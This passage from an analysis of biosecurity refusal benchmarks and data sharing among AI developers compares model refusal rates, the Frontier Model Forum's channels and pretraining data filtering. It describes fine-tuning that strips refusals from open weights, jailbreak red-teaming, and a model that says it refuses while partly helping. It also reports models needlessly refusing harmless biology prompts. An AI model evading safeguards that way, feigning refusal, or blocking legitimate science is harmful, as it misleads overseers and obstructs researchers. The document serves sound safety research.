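Developers can object that more detail would help attackers or spoil the tests. Reed and colleagues answer that a company can black out a pathogen's name in a sample question, and that publishing one question does little harm to a test. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues would have the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the details, though they still couldn't repeat the test. Three reports from one spring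 are also a narrow sample, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

### How much danger the public sets leave out

Critics of openness can point out that researchers have published refusal data mainly where it was safe. Weidener and colleagues built their main prompts by inserting proteins from public databases into standard tasks. Such prompts reveal little about what a weapons expert would ask, unlike those that specialists wrote for BioTIER. The 15 prompts that come closest to a real attack stayed private.

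RefusalBench published a hash of each of these prompts instead of the text. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the wording. Someone who later obtains the prompts can confirm that they are the originals, but a reader with only the hashes cannot judge whether a model should have refused them. The public therefore can't see the prompts behind RefusalBench's most alarming finding, which is that three models, including Mistral Large 3, refused only one of 75 attempts at them.

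Supporters can reply that the 15 withheld prompts are less than a tenth of the total, and that outsiders don't need them to measure over-refusal. They can add that a policy of keeping all biology prompts private would have needlessly withheld the other 141, which are safe to release. This reply seems right for harmless prompts, but it doesn't help a small developer that wants to know whether its model refuses realistic requests for a weapon.

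Several supporters of openness accept some limits. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for material that could be dangerous or commercially sensitive, and Wintermute and colleagues describe restricted access as accepted practice in biosecurity. The Frontier Model Forum would go further and restrict anything that might draw attention to misuse. The two sides therefore disagree most about prompts that are harmless in themselves but reveal which subjects worry experts.

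### What happens when models have seen the test

Training on public prompts could quickly spoil a small refusal test. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 to answer RefusalBench's 47 benign prompts and changed nothing else, the model's *J* would rise from 0.234 to 1. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a "sealed exam" because of this risk.

A test kept off the internet may still become familiar to the developers it is supposed to check, because testers must send the prompts to the company whose model they are testing. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed how researchers had passed test data to OpenAI's models in ways that let the company use it for further training. *TRUCE* (2024) cites an estimate that more than 4 million data points have leaked to closed models such as ChatGPT. Wintermute and colleagues ran their restricted tasks on models from four companies, any of which could have kept a copy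 unless its terms prevented it.

If models are trained on RefusalBench's public prompts, anyone can partly remedy this by putting new proteins into its standard tasks, which easily produces fresh prompts. That wouldn't work for BioTIER's handwritten prompts. Training on public prompts also does less harm to a refusal test than to a test of knowledge. Memorising exam answers raises a model's score without making it more capable, but learning from benign prompts to answer ordinary protein questions makes it more useful to scientists, even if somebody must then write a new test.

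### Open methods with closed prompts

BioSecBench-Refusal is roughly a compromise, with a public method and almost no public prompts. Another biologist could build a similar test and see whether the same pattern appears. But if the results differed, nobody outside could tell whether the models had changed or the tasks were different.

An evaluator without a stake in the result can make up for some of this. SecureBio spent a week in April 2026 testing unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 and published its own assessment, so the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. It measured the model's ability with the biological filters off, but an outsider could report on refusals in the same way. *TRUCE* adds that an auditor should be able to check the quality of a private test, which would partly address Bansal and Maini's worry about biased test owners.

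These arrangements would suit regulators and journalists better than start-ups. A start-up with no biologists cannot turn a published method into good prompts, and an auditor's approval doesn't give it any prompts to run on its model. Scientists who think a refusal is wrong also need to see the prompt.

For outside checking, the 61 routine tasks matter more than the 46 hazardous ones. The case for withholding the routine tasks is also weaker, because they all come from published research. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that these tasks are free of risk, and developers could train on them if they were published. The team could still release the least sensitive ones and let an auditor inspect the rest.

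## Whether academics and open-weight developers are left out

The restricted channels differ in whom they admit. A university laboratory cannot join the Frontier Model Forum, but it can apply to SecureBio for BioTIER, the gated set of 542 biology prompts. In the table below, "excluded" means that a channel's rules or stated purpose keep a group out, and "unknown" means that the parties have not said. The table omits open sets such as RefusalBench, which anyone can download.

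| Group | Frontier Model Forum's channel | Government institutes | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | Documented | Documented for Anthropic and OpenAI; testing agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft; unknown for Amazon and Meta | Possible on application |
| Other US developers | Unknown; the Forum plans a trial | Testing agreement with xAI; unknown for others | Documented for Reflection |
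| Chinese developers | Unknown | Excluded from CAISI's confidential help | Possible on application, though nationality may matter |
| European developers | Unknown | Unknown | Possible on application |
| Academics | Excluded from membership; other access unknown | Documented for joint research; unknown for prompts | Possible on application |
| Independent evaluators | Excluded from membership; other access unknown | Research agreements with SecureBio and RAND; unknown what they receive | Possible on application |
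| Government institutes | Unknown | Documented | Unknown |

Sharing may be happening in some of the cases listed as unknown. The Forum's reporting tiers would let developers send detailed findings to government agencies and trusted researchers without anyone having to announce it. But a company with a testing agreement has not necessarily received any prompts.

### What the Forum asks of a member

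According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside safety research. Its internal reviews must be able to delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

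The first of these conditions rules out nearly every university and independent evaluator, however trustworthy. A small company might struggle with the cost. But the criteria don't include nationality or require members to keep their models' weights private.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, which later admitted Amazon and Meta. In February 2026 the Forum said that it intended to try sharing information with outside parties, "starting with other frontier AI companies". xAI would fit that description better than a start-up with 20 employees, and universities would be included later, if at all.

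The Frontier Model Forum did not name any company that would take part in the trial. In June, its *FMF Information Sharing* page still described the agreement as one that its member firms had signed, and the Forum had listed no update since the February announcement. A company could have quietly joined the trial or signed a separate agreement, so it is unknown whether any has joined.

Chinese developers seem unlikely to be included. Members have used the channel to look for people in China who copy their models, and they would hardly want to tell a suspected copier how they detect copying. No published rule excludes Chinese companies, though, and excluding them has a drawback. Most models from Chinese laboratories are open-weight, according to the Hindustan Times article on copying, so people anywhere can run them without supervision.

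### Open weights inside and outside the Forum

Releasing open-weight models is different from being outside the Forum, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI and Meta belong to the Forum and have released open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Muse Glimmer. They can train those models on synthetic examples based on what other members tell them. xAI is outside the Forum and offers its latest Grok models as a hosted service. A rule about open weights would therefore affect some members, and a rule about membership affects some companies that keep their weights closed.

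Reflection is an outsider and an open-weight developer that released its first model, Beam, in November 2026. Its experience is the best evidence against the claim that such companies cannot get the data they need. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company ran all 542 BioTIER prompts three times each on Beam and 12 other open models. Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse when it doesn't know who is asking, the second-highest share of the 13 models, behind Muse Glimmer and just ahead of GPT-OSS-120B. It responded properly to 97.2% of the 144 harmless prompts.

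Reflection also used SecureBio's text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and its tests of molecular biology, advanced biological reasoning, laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, and DNA design with software tools. A company can evidently get this material before it has released any models. How long approval took and what Reflection had to promise are unknown.

### Where Beam's training examples came from

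Those are all tests. Reflection made or bought the examples it used to train Beam to refuse, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* names neither the Forum nor any government agency as a source.

Reflection trained its model in rounds. After each round, it generated prompts that drew harmful answers or needless refusals from the model, and added them to the training data for the next round. Vendors supplied more examples that people had selected or written. The security company Gray Swan supplied synthetic jailbreaks, and Reflection also trained on the failures that its testers found. Two firms, Handshake and Mercor, spent 1,500 hours trying to get bad answers out of the model on 13 subjects, including biological and chemical weapons. If they divided the time evenly, each subject got about 115 hours. Reflection doesn't break down its examples by subject, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned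 biology or chemistry.

Reflection didn't need experts to write the example answers. It gave a model its written safety policy and a request, had it produce several answers with the reasoning behind them, and used a second model to discard answers that helped with harm or refused something harmless. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer repeated the policy. Reflection trained Beam on the results without showing it the policy, so Beam had to learn the principles. Any developer with a good policy can copy this procedure, so the prompts are the scarce part of refusal data.

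Model size also mattered. Before training Beam, Reflection trained a separate "teacher" model on safety and later passed its behaviour on to Beam. When the company enlarged the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, keeping the data and method the same, over-refusal fell by 48.7% on an early version of Reflection's own test. The teacher also became slightly worse at refusing harmful requests, by 3.1%. A company can therefore reduce needless refusals somewhat by using a bigger model, though this costs far more than a few hundred good prompts.

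### How far Beam answers the complaint

Beam did well against other open models, but it still answered about 141 of the 398 prompts it should have refused. It also refused a smaller share of the catastrophic prompts (62.9%) than of the dual-use research prompts (67.3%). Ideally it would refuse a larger share of the catastrophic prompts, because they are more dangerous. Expert examples that distinguish the two kinds of prompt might have helped.

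Reflection's own test points to the same weakness. It contains 1,500 conversations in 15 categories of harm, written by people at three vendors. In about half of them, the user tries to get around the model's limits. Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of the harmful requests about biological weapons and 86.2% of those about chemical weapons. Across all 15 categories, it complied with 87.7% of the plainly harmless requests but only 70.8% of the harmless requests in the grey area, which were legitimate but sensitive. These grey-area requests are equivalent to close-to-boundary prompts, and Reflection's home-made data evidently had not established which side of the boundary they fall on.

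The other reservation concerns money. Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's advanced processors for one stage of Beam's training and hired several outside firms to attack the model. Anyone who can pay can also buy expert-written examples without going through the Forum. This answers the complaint that the Forum shuts out well-funded rivals, but it does little for a university group or a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model on a small budget.

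Reflection may help academics and open-weight developers, because it plans to publish its test. If the release includes all 200 conversations on biological and chemical weapons, small developers would get human-written chemistry prompts, both ones a model should refuse and ones it should answer, which would help fill the gap that BioTIER leaves. But a full release would also make the dangerous requests public. Reflection hasn't yet shown how it will weigh that risk against the benefit to small developers.

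### Refusals that a user can remove

Refusal data may not be what open-weight developers most need. Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it, and further training can remove the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers could consistently undo existing methods of making safeguards resist such training within several hundred training steps or fewer. That is very little work compared with building the model. Only one person has to do it, because they can then pass the altered model on to people with no technical skill.

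Refusal training hides a model's knowledge without deleting it. On SecureBio's test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, though four others were within a point. SecureBio says that a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. Someone who removed Beam's refusals could presumably get that knowledge from it.

Reflection justifies releasing Beam by comparing it with other models. It rates Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that the release doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. If that is right, better refusal data would reduce the danger from Beam only modestly, because someone Beam refused could use a more compliant model. The argument is less reassuring when every developer makes it, because each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

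Refusals still have some value in an open-weight model because most people will never retrain it, and many will use it through a company that hosts it. Needless refusals also hinder scientists whether or not an attacker can remove them. Harmless prompts near the refusal boundary may therefore be more useful to an open-weight developer than dangerous ones. The harmless prompts are also safer to share, so withholding them from open-weight developers in particular is harder to justify.

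### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

The main alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the text it learns from during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology from this text and tested whether the resulting models could be taught the missing material later.

Their filter has two stages. They gave a language model 24,453 biology documents related to possible misuse and had it list terms that indicate such content. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms passed automatically, and these made up more than 90% of the total. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could then sort the rest into those to keep and those to remove.

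The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It trained one on unfiltered text. For another, it removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For a third, it used the same filter in the main phase, but in the final phase the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and judged nearly half of them harmless, so the team removed only 4.96%.

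O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. The filtered models scored poorly on it but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The best methods applied to a finished model failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

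The method also takes little computing. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as much text. If processing time rose in proportion, filtering all of it would take about half a day on the 10,500 processors that Reflection used elsewhere. Reflection filtered Beam's pretraining text for personal data and sexual content, but put off filtering for particular dangers until future models.

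### Limits of filtering

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But no defence they tried, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. This gap is serious because open models with search tools are now ordinary products.

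The experiment was also small. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half the WMDP-Bio questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters as these 6.9-billion-parameter models. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining text, which this experiment didn't test. The test covers only proxies for dangerous knowledge, so the results also depend on how well those proxies represent it.

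Filtering training data also limits how much a model can help scientists. A company can lift a refusal for a verified researcher, but it cannot easily add knowledge that the model never learned. The researcher would have to supply the relevant papers, and an attacker can get around filtering in the same way.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews some later evidence from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers partly reversed this with further training, and the altered model showed a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough by itself.

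This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it may seem to, because a DNA model can regain an ability from a fairly compact set of sequences, while the practical knowledge in a language model is spread over many kinds of text. The attacks on the filtered language models also used only 300 million tokens, about a two-thousandth of the models' original training text, so a more determined attacker might have succeeded. Filtering probably makes misuse of an open model slower and more expensive without preventing it, while refusal training may not do even that once the weights are public.

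A developer that filters its training data still needs restricted data, because someone has to decide which biology is dangerous before it can be removed. O'Brien and colleagues drew their word list from a gated collection, and their classifier needed examples that experts had labelled. BioTIER's full name, Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal, reflects this overlap between filtering and refusal. An open-weight developer could do more with SecureBio's detailed categories and some labelled documents than with another thousand examples of refusals.

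### What academics can get, and what they study

The gated collection behind *Deep Ignorance* is also the clearest documented case of researchers outside the companies getting restricted biological data. Its owners give it to people who register. The *Deep Ignorance* team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and UK AISI, a government institute that seven of the ten members listed as an affiliation. Academics and the institute worked closely together, but this doesn't show that the institute gave the team any company's prompts, and the team may never have wanted them.

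SecureBio publishes no figures on applications for BioTIER, so we don't know how often academics are refused or give up waiting. It would be unfair to treat the lack of figures as evidence that SecureBio either welcomes or excludes them.

The effect on research is clearer than its cause. O'Brien and colleagues studied harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and RefusalBench's public prompts are similarly mild. SecureBio and the developers produce most of the public findings on whether models would refuse a capable attacker's questions.

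Either a lack of access or academics' own preferences could produce this pattern. Researchers want to publish their materials so that others can repeat the work, and they can't do that with a restricted set. An ethics board may also prefer harmless questions. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models, code and training text, which it could not have done so freely if they had contained actual hazardous material.

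That release helps other academics avoid part of the problem. They can compare filtered and unfiltered models that are otherwise alike, and study how the missing text changes a model's behaviour, without handling a dangerous document or paying to train a model from scratch. Open weights also help, because a researcher can test Beam directly, without a company filter or an account that could be suspended. But the researcher still has to apply for realistic prompts to find out whether Beam refuses them.

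## Whether sharing strengthens safeguards across the industry

The case for each restricted channel depends on the claim that shared refusal data helps a developer find and close gaps it would otherwise have missed, so that its model refuses more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. The whole industry becomes safer only if enough developers do this that people cannot take a refused question to another model.

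A rise in one company's score after an exchange would be weak evidence for the claim, because developers often adjust their safeguards for reasons of their own. A better test would give data on one topic to some developers a few months before others, and then try prompts on all of them that none had seen. Suppose the early recipients' refusals rise from 40% to 70% while the others' rise from 40% to 55%. The estimated effect of sharing is

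(70 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 15 percentage points

In this invented example, the recipients would probably have gained the other 15 points anyway. No developer or institute is publicly known to have run such a comparison on refusal data. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing has supported its members' safety work but does not quantify the effect. Outsiders must therefore rely on tests of finished models, and SecureBio's BioTIER covers many more models than the open benchmarks do.

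### How 52 models responded to the same prompts

Marshall and colleagues sent BioTIER's 542 prompts to 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. They ran each prompt ten times, at a high reasoning setting and without tools. A response blocked by the company's filter counted as a refusal, and BioTIER's three grading models voted on the rest. The graders checked whether a response gave the requested content, so a full answer that opened with a warning counted as an answer, and polite generalities counted as a refusal. All three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

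Refusal rates for dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among the open-weight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest rate, at 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

Grading by substance matters because a model can say it refuses and still help. In SecureBio's April test of the unreleased GPT-5.5, the model stated a refusal in every run on one set of tasks, yet some of its responses met part of the task.

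Each BioTIER test is a single message in English, so the scores don't measure how well a model resists a persistent user or a deliberate attack. The scoring is also binary, so a wrong and useless answer counts the same as an accurate one. Marshall and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on the information someone could get, and don't claim to measure real-world help.

The scores may also depend on who runs the test. Reflection ran BioTIER on its own model, Beam, which refused 64.6% of dangerous prompts. It found that GPT-oss 120B refused almost as many, but SecureBio had measured only 47.1% for GPT-oss 120B. Differences in settings or grading could explain this. A gap of 10 or 15 points between two published scores therefore doesn't mean much unless the same team measured both in the same way.

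### Members and non-members compared

The results include models from four of the six companies that the Frontier Model Forum lists as members, but none from Amazon or Microsoft. The table below shows how many of the 398 dangerous prompts each developer's strictest and most permissive models answered. A prompt counts as answered if the model refused it in six or fewer of the ten runs. (The totals are calculated from percentages that Marshall and colleagues published for each model.)

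| Developer | Forum member | Models tested | Answered by strictest model | Answered by most permissive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 10 | 14 | 301 |
| xAI | No | 2 | 86 | 92 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 23 | 101 | 357 |
| Google | Yes | 5 | 200 | 367 |
| Z.ai | No | 1 | 284 | 284 |
| Alibaba | No | 3 | 292 | 337 |
| DeepSeek | No | 2 | 322 | 379 |
| Moonshot | No | 2 | 324 | 343 |
| Meta | Yes | 1 | 353 | 353 |
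| Mistral | No | 3 | 359 | 364 |

The median model from a Forum member answered 200 dangerous prompts, compared with 324 for the median model from a non-member. That favours the members, but their models' results span nearly the whole range. xAI's Grok 4.20 correctly refused 80.2% in its first test, more than any model from OpenAI, Google or Meta. A later model, Grok 4.6, did much better than earlier versions and scored best of all the models that LatchBio had tried on BioSecBench-Refusal, which the company helped to build. LatchBio does not explain the improvement.

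Membership has not made the companies' models behave alike, but this doesn't show that sharing had no effect, since members might have done worse without it. Non-members are also a poor comparison group because they may receive similar help elsewhere. xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, and the Forum's planned trial with outside companies could have included xAI without any announcement. The comparison could also overstate the effect of sharing, since companies that join a safety organisation may already have cared more about safety than those that didn't.

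Comparing models from before and after the Forum's agreement of March 2025 doesn't settle whether sharing strengthens safeguards. OpenAI's o1, released about three months before the agreement, answered 140 dangerous prompts, and GPT-5.5, released more than a year after it, answered 137. The similar counts don't necessarily mean there was no progress, because SecureBio tested both models in spring 2026, and by then OpenAI could have placed newer filters in front of o1.

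Google's record looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 353 dangerous prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 226, a drop of 127. DeepSeek, a non-member, went from 379 with V3.1 to 322 with V4 Pro, a drop of 57. Google's larger drop is consistent with membership helping, but also with Google spending more on safety.

Anthropic's results suggest that access to data is often not the main obstacle. The company could apply whatever it had learned from others to both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which belong to the same generation, yet Opus 4 answered 38 dangerous prompts and Sonnet 4 answered 301. Marshall and colleagues attribute such differences to Anthropic's policy of applying its strictest protections to its most capable models. A developer can know how to make a model refuse a request but decide that the model doesn't need to. Shared data can change that decision only if the company concludes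 from it that the model is dangerous.

### Scores that change after release

SecureBio tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Dangerous prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, a filter was blocking the request in nearly every case, so Google had apparently added a filter or made one stricter. The share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered hardly changed. A developer can therefore refuse far more dangerous requests while still answering about as many harmless ones, at least if its model refused few dangerous requests to begin with.

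These changes make a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Google and OpenAI belong to the same Forum and signed the same agreement, yet Gemini's score rose by 28 points while GPT-5.5's fell by about 15. Sharing might seem to have helped or done harm, depending on which company one looked at. Some of the first tests also took place weeks apart, so the panel's ranking may partly reflect when each model was tested.

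SecureBio now runs the test regularly and publishes the results. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of dangerous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing nearly 99% of the dangerous ones. Both changes came from the companies' filters.

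Anthropic has said that it continued to reduce false alarms from its classifiers, which is consistent with the improvement in Opus 5.5. Shared prompts near the refusal boundary ought to be most useful for this, but the company hasn't said whether anything it received from others helped.

### How much one permissive model undoes

Stricter refusals at one company do little if people can ask another company's model. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 dangerous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of them, or 95.2%. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388, or 97.5%. All 52 models refused the remaining ten.

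Adding models makes so little difference because they tend to refuse the same prompts. DeepSeek refused 19 prompts. If a second model refused 8% of prompts at random, it would refuse only one or two of those 19, but the actual second model refused 14. Even permissive models apparently detect the same small group of obviously dangerous requests.

Fixing the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, would not solve the problem, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would still answer 367 prompts. Of the 52 models, 31 each answered more than half of the dangerous prompts, and 20 of those 31 came from Forum members. Many of the 20 are old or small, and companies may see little reason to improve them. But a company can place a new filter in front of any model it hosts, so the members could considerably reduce the number of permissive models on their own. This would not work for open-weight models that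 people have already downloaded.

The caution of the other 46 models therefore makes almost no difference to a person willing to try six. Stronger refusals at a few firms would still stop people who use only one familiar chatbot and give up when it refuses. It is hard to say how many dangerous people would give up that easily. A serious attacker presumably wouldn't, but someone only beginning to consider an attack might.

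Supporters of work on the leading models reply that the count treats all answers as equally useful. A weak model may answer a question badly, so refusals matter most in the models that could give real help. To see how far this goes, let *c* be how useful a model's answers are and *r* the share of dangerous requests it refuses. The help that someone can expect from the model is roughly

*c* × (1 − *r*)

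and a person who is free to choose will use the model with the highest value.

Suppose a leading model has *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, which gives 0.5. A weaker and more permissive model has *c* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.05, which gives 0.38. If the leading developer raises its refusals to 95%, its own model drops to 0.05, and the most help available anywhere falls from 0.5 to 0.38. This is a real gain, but raising refusals further to 99% achieves nothing, because the weaker model now sets the limit. If the weaker model improves until *c* = 0.8, it offers 0.76 and the leading developer's caution no longer protects against anyone who looks around. (All these values are invented.)

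The result depends on how far the permissive models lag behind. When Marshall and colleagues considered only the four leading closed models that they retested in July, at least one of them answered around 60% of the dangerous prompts, compared with 97.5% for the full panel. Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three had all refused. Restricting an attacker to the strongest models would therefore reduce the number of prompts answered, but the three less strict ones would together still answer most of them.

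SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. If that is right, stricter refusals in the leading models delay the spread of their newest abilities but do little to limit the spread of older ones. SecureBio also reports that the leading models have exceeded its human-expert baselines in biology, so a permissive model a few months behind may already outperform most specialists.

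There is some evidence that this knowledge matters less than the test scores suggest. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which beginners tried laboratory procedures related to virology with or without help from mid-2025 models. The models produced no statistically significant improvement overall, though they seemed to help with some steps. So many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If models of that age give beginners little practical help, the leading models matter more than one would expect from counting answered prompts, because they're the most likely to give more help.

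This argument supports sharing among the companies that build the most capable models, which is roughly the Forum's approach. But it also gives those companies a reason to include the developers of the best open-weight models, which will match today's most capable models within months.

### A gap that most models share

The clearest case for private sharing is a theme on which almost every model failed, even though SecureBio thinks models should refuse its prompts no matter who asks. Of the 52 models, 36 answered every prompt on the theme, and even the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered half. The theme accounts for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts answered by each of the four strictest models.

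Marshall and colleagues withhold the theme's name. SecureBio generally withholds hazardous material, and it treats everything in BioTIER's refusal set as hazardous. Publishing the name would direct people to a dangerous subject that nearly any model will help them with, so it would probably do harm until developers fixed the problem.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI employ or hire specialists in biology, and all of them left this theme largely unguarded. More internal testing of the same kind might not find the gap. An outsider who already knows about it could send each company the name of the theme, a few of the prompts, an explanation of the danger and some harmless questions on the same subject. A company could use this small amount of data within days. SecureBio says it can build follow-up tests for such gaps and inform developers so they can fix them.

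But the companies may already know about the theme and disagree that it's dangerous, perhaps because they think textbooks cover it or that refusing would hinder too many researchers. Sharing prompts would then change nothing by itself, and the companies would need to debate with SecureBio what models should refuse. A private exchange is still a good way to find out which explanation is right, because a company that had overlooked the theme would probably act on the prompts, and one that disagreed would say why.

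Claude Opus 5.5's results suggest that a developer can close most of the gap. Opus 4.8 answered 22 dangerous prompts in May, nearly half of them on this theme. Opus 5.5 refused 99% of the dangerous prompts and answered only about four, so it must have refused most of the prompts on the theme that Opus 4.8 answered. However, it also refused more than 60% of the harmless prompts in late October, while most earlier Claude models had refused less than 15%. Anthropic may have closed the gap by blocking much of biology, which it could do without knowing about the theme. It could also have learned of the theme from SecureBio or found it independently. SecureBio's November report doesn't break down its overall scores by theme, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

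Marshall and colleagues also warn that a common approach could give every company the same blind spots. The risk is real, but for a person who can switch models, shared gaps are better than scattered ones. Suppose that four companies each miss 10% of dangerous themes. If they miss them independently, the share of themes that at least one company leaves open is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If all four companies miss the same themes, only 10% of themes are open. But a shared list makes the remaining gaps harder to notice, because no company has a rival whose model handles them correctly. Companies can limit this problem by telling each other about the gaps they find while continuing to write their own tests.

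### Two industries that already share such data

Companies that make DNA to order have had a similar arrangement since 2009, when several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members check customers' orders against a shared database of sequences from regulated pathogens, which saves each firm from compiling its own. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) provides the best evidence that private sharing improves this screening. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that screening software often missed versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They reported this privately to the software's suppliers and worked with them on a fix. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

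That case supports nearly all of the causal claim, because it includes a gap the suppliers had missed, a private warning, a repair and a measured result. But sharing did not make the whole industry reliable. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers had filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. A customer needs only one supplier to fill an order, just as a user needs only one AI model to comply with a request.

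The other precedent is a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it in December 2016, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism now runs it. The hashes let a platform recognise a known video without receiving a copy. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, members added hashes for more than 800 versions of the attacker's video. Facebook reported removing 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked during upload.

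Those figures show that automatic matching can work on a very large scale, but they don't show how much sharing helped, because Facebook did not say how many copies it recognised only through another company's hashes. The method also suits videos better than chatbot questions, because reposts of a video are mostly copies of one file, while users can word the same dangerous question in thousands of ways.

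## Whether developers can share less than the data itself

Every added recipient makes a refusal dataset harder to protect and can also make it less useful. Owners therefore have reason to consider substitutes that let another developer find or fix a weakness without receiving the prompts. They have looked for something similar to the shared hashes of terrorist videos, which let a platform block a file it has never held. Several substitutes exist, and some keep much more of the data's usefulness than others.

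### What each added recipient costs

Each recipient keeps its own copy, so sharing the data creates more places from which it could be stolen. This risk is inferred and not based on recorded thefts, but holders of such material do worry about security. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its tests of dangerous capabilities, including the changes it had yet to make. A start-up holding the same prompts would need similar protection but would have much less money for it.

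Running the test can also send prompts to companies beyond the approved recipients. BioTIER's three grading models are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They judge each answer against the question, so a university that ran the test as Marshall and colleagues did would send most of its prompts to all three companies, whichever model it was testing. Marshall and colleagues also had Gemini models rate every approved prompt during development. The companies may delete what they receive, but the owner has to rely on their terms for that.

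Prompts shared with a developer can end up in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2026 that such leaks inflate scores more in larger models. If the same is true of refusal tests, a leaked test would be least reliable for the most capable models. A contract can forbid training on the prompts, but it can't guarantee that a developer won't train on them by accident.

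If several companies train on the same dataset, their models may also learn the same mistakes. RefusalBench's labels, for example, count refusal as correct for some requests that could lead to antidotes. Nobody is known to have trained on these labels, but if six companies did, all six models might refuse requests from antidote researchers.

Suppose each of six companies has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly treating a harmless topic as dangerous. The chance that all six refuse the topic is one in a million if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they share one set of labels. For dangerous requests, it is better for companies to have the same gaps than different ones, because different gaps leave more requests that at least one model will answer. Mistakes in shared data therefore hurt scientists most. The data's owner should have outside biologists check the labels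 on harmless topics before anyone trains on them.

### Taxonomies and the prompts written from them

A taxonomy of prompt themes is the least an owner can usefully share, and a recipient can check it against its own tests. BioTIER's taxonomy has dangerous themes and 24 harmless ones, ten of which are close to the boundary between the two. Sharing only the themes keeps the wording of the prompts private.

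However, a developer can't run a taxonomy on its model to learn which themes the model fails. SecureBio has published its themes but hasn't named the one that nearly every model fails. An attacker would gain more from knowing which theme that is than from having the list.

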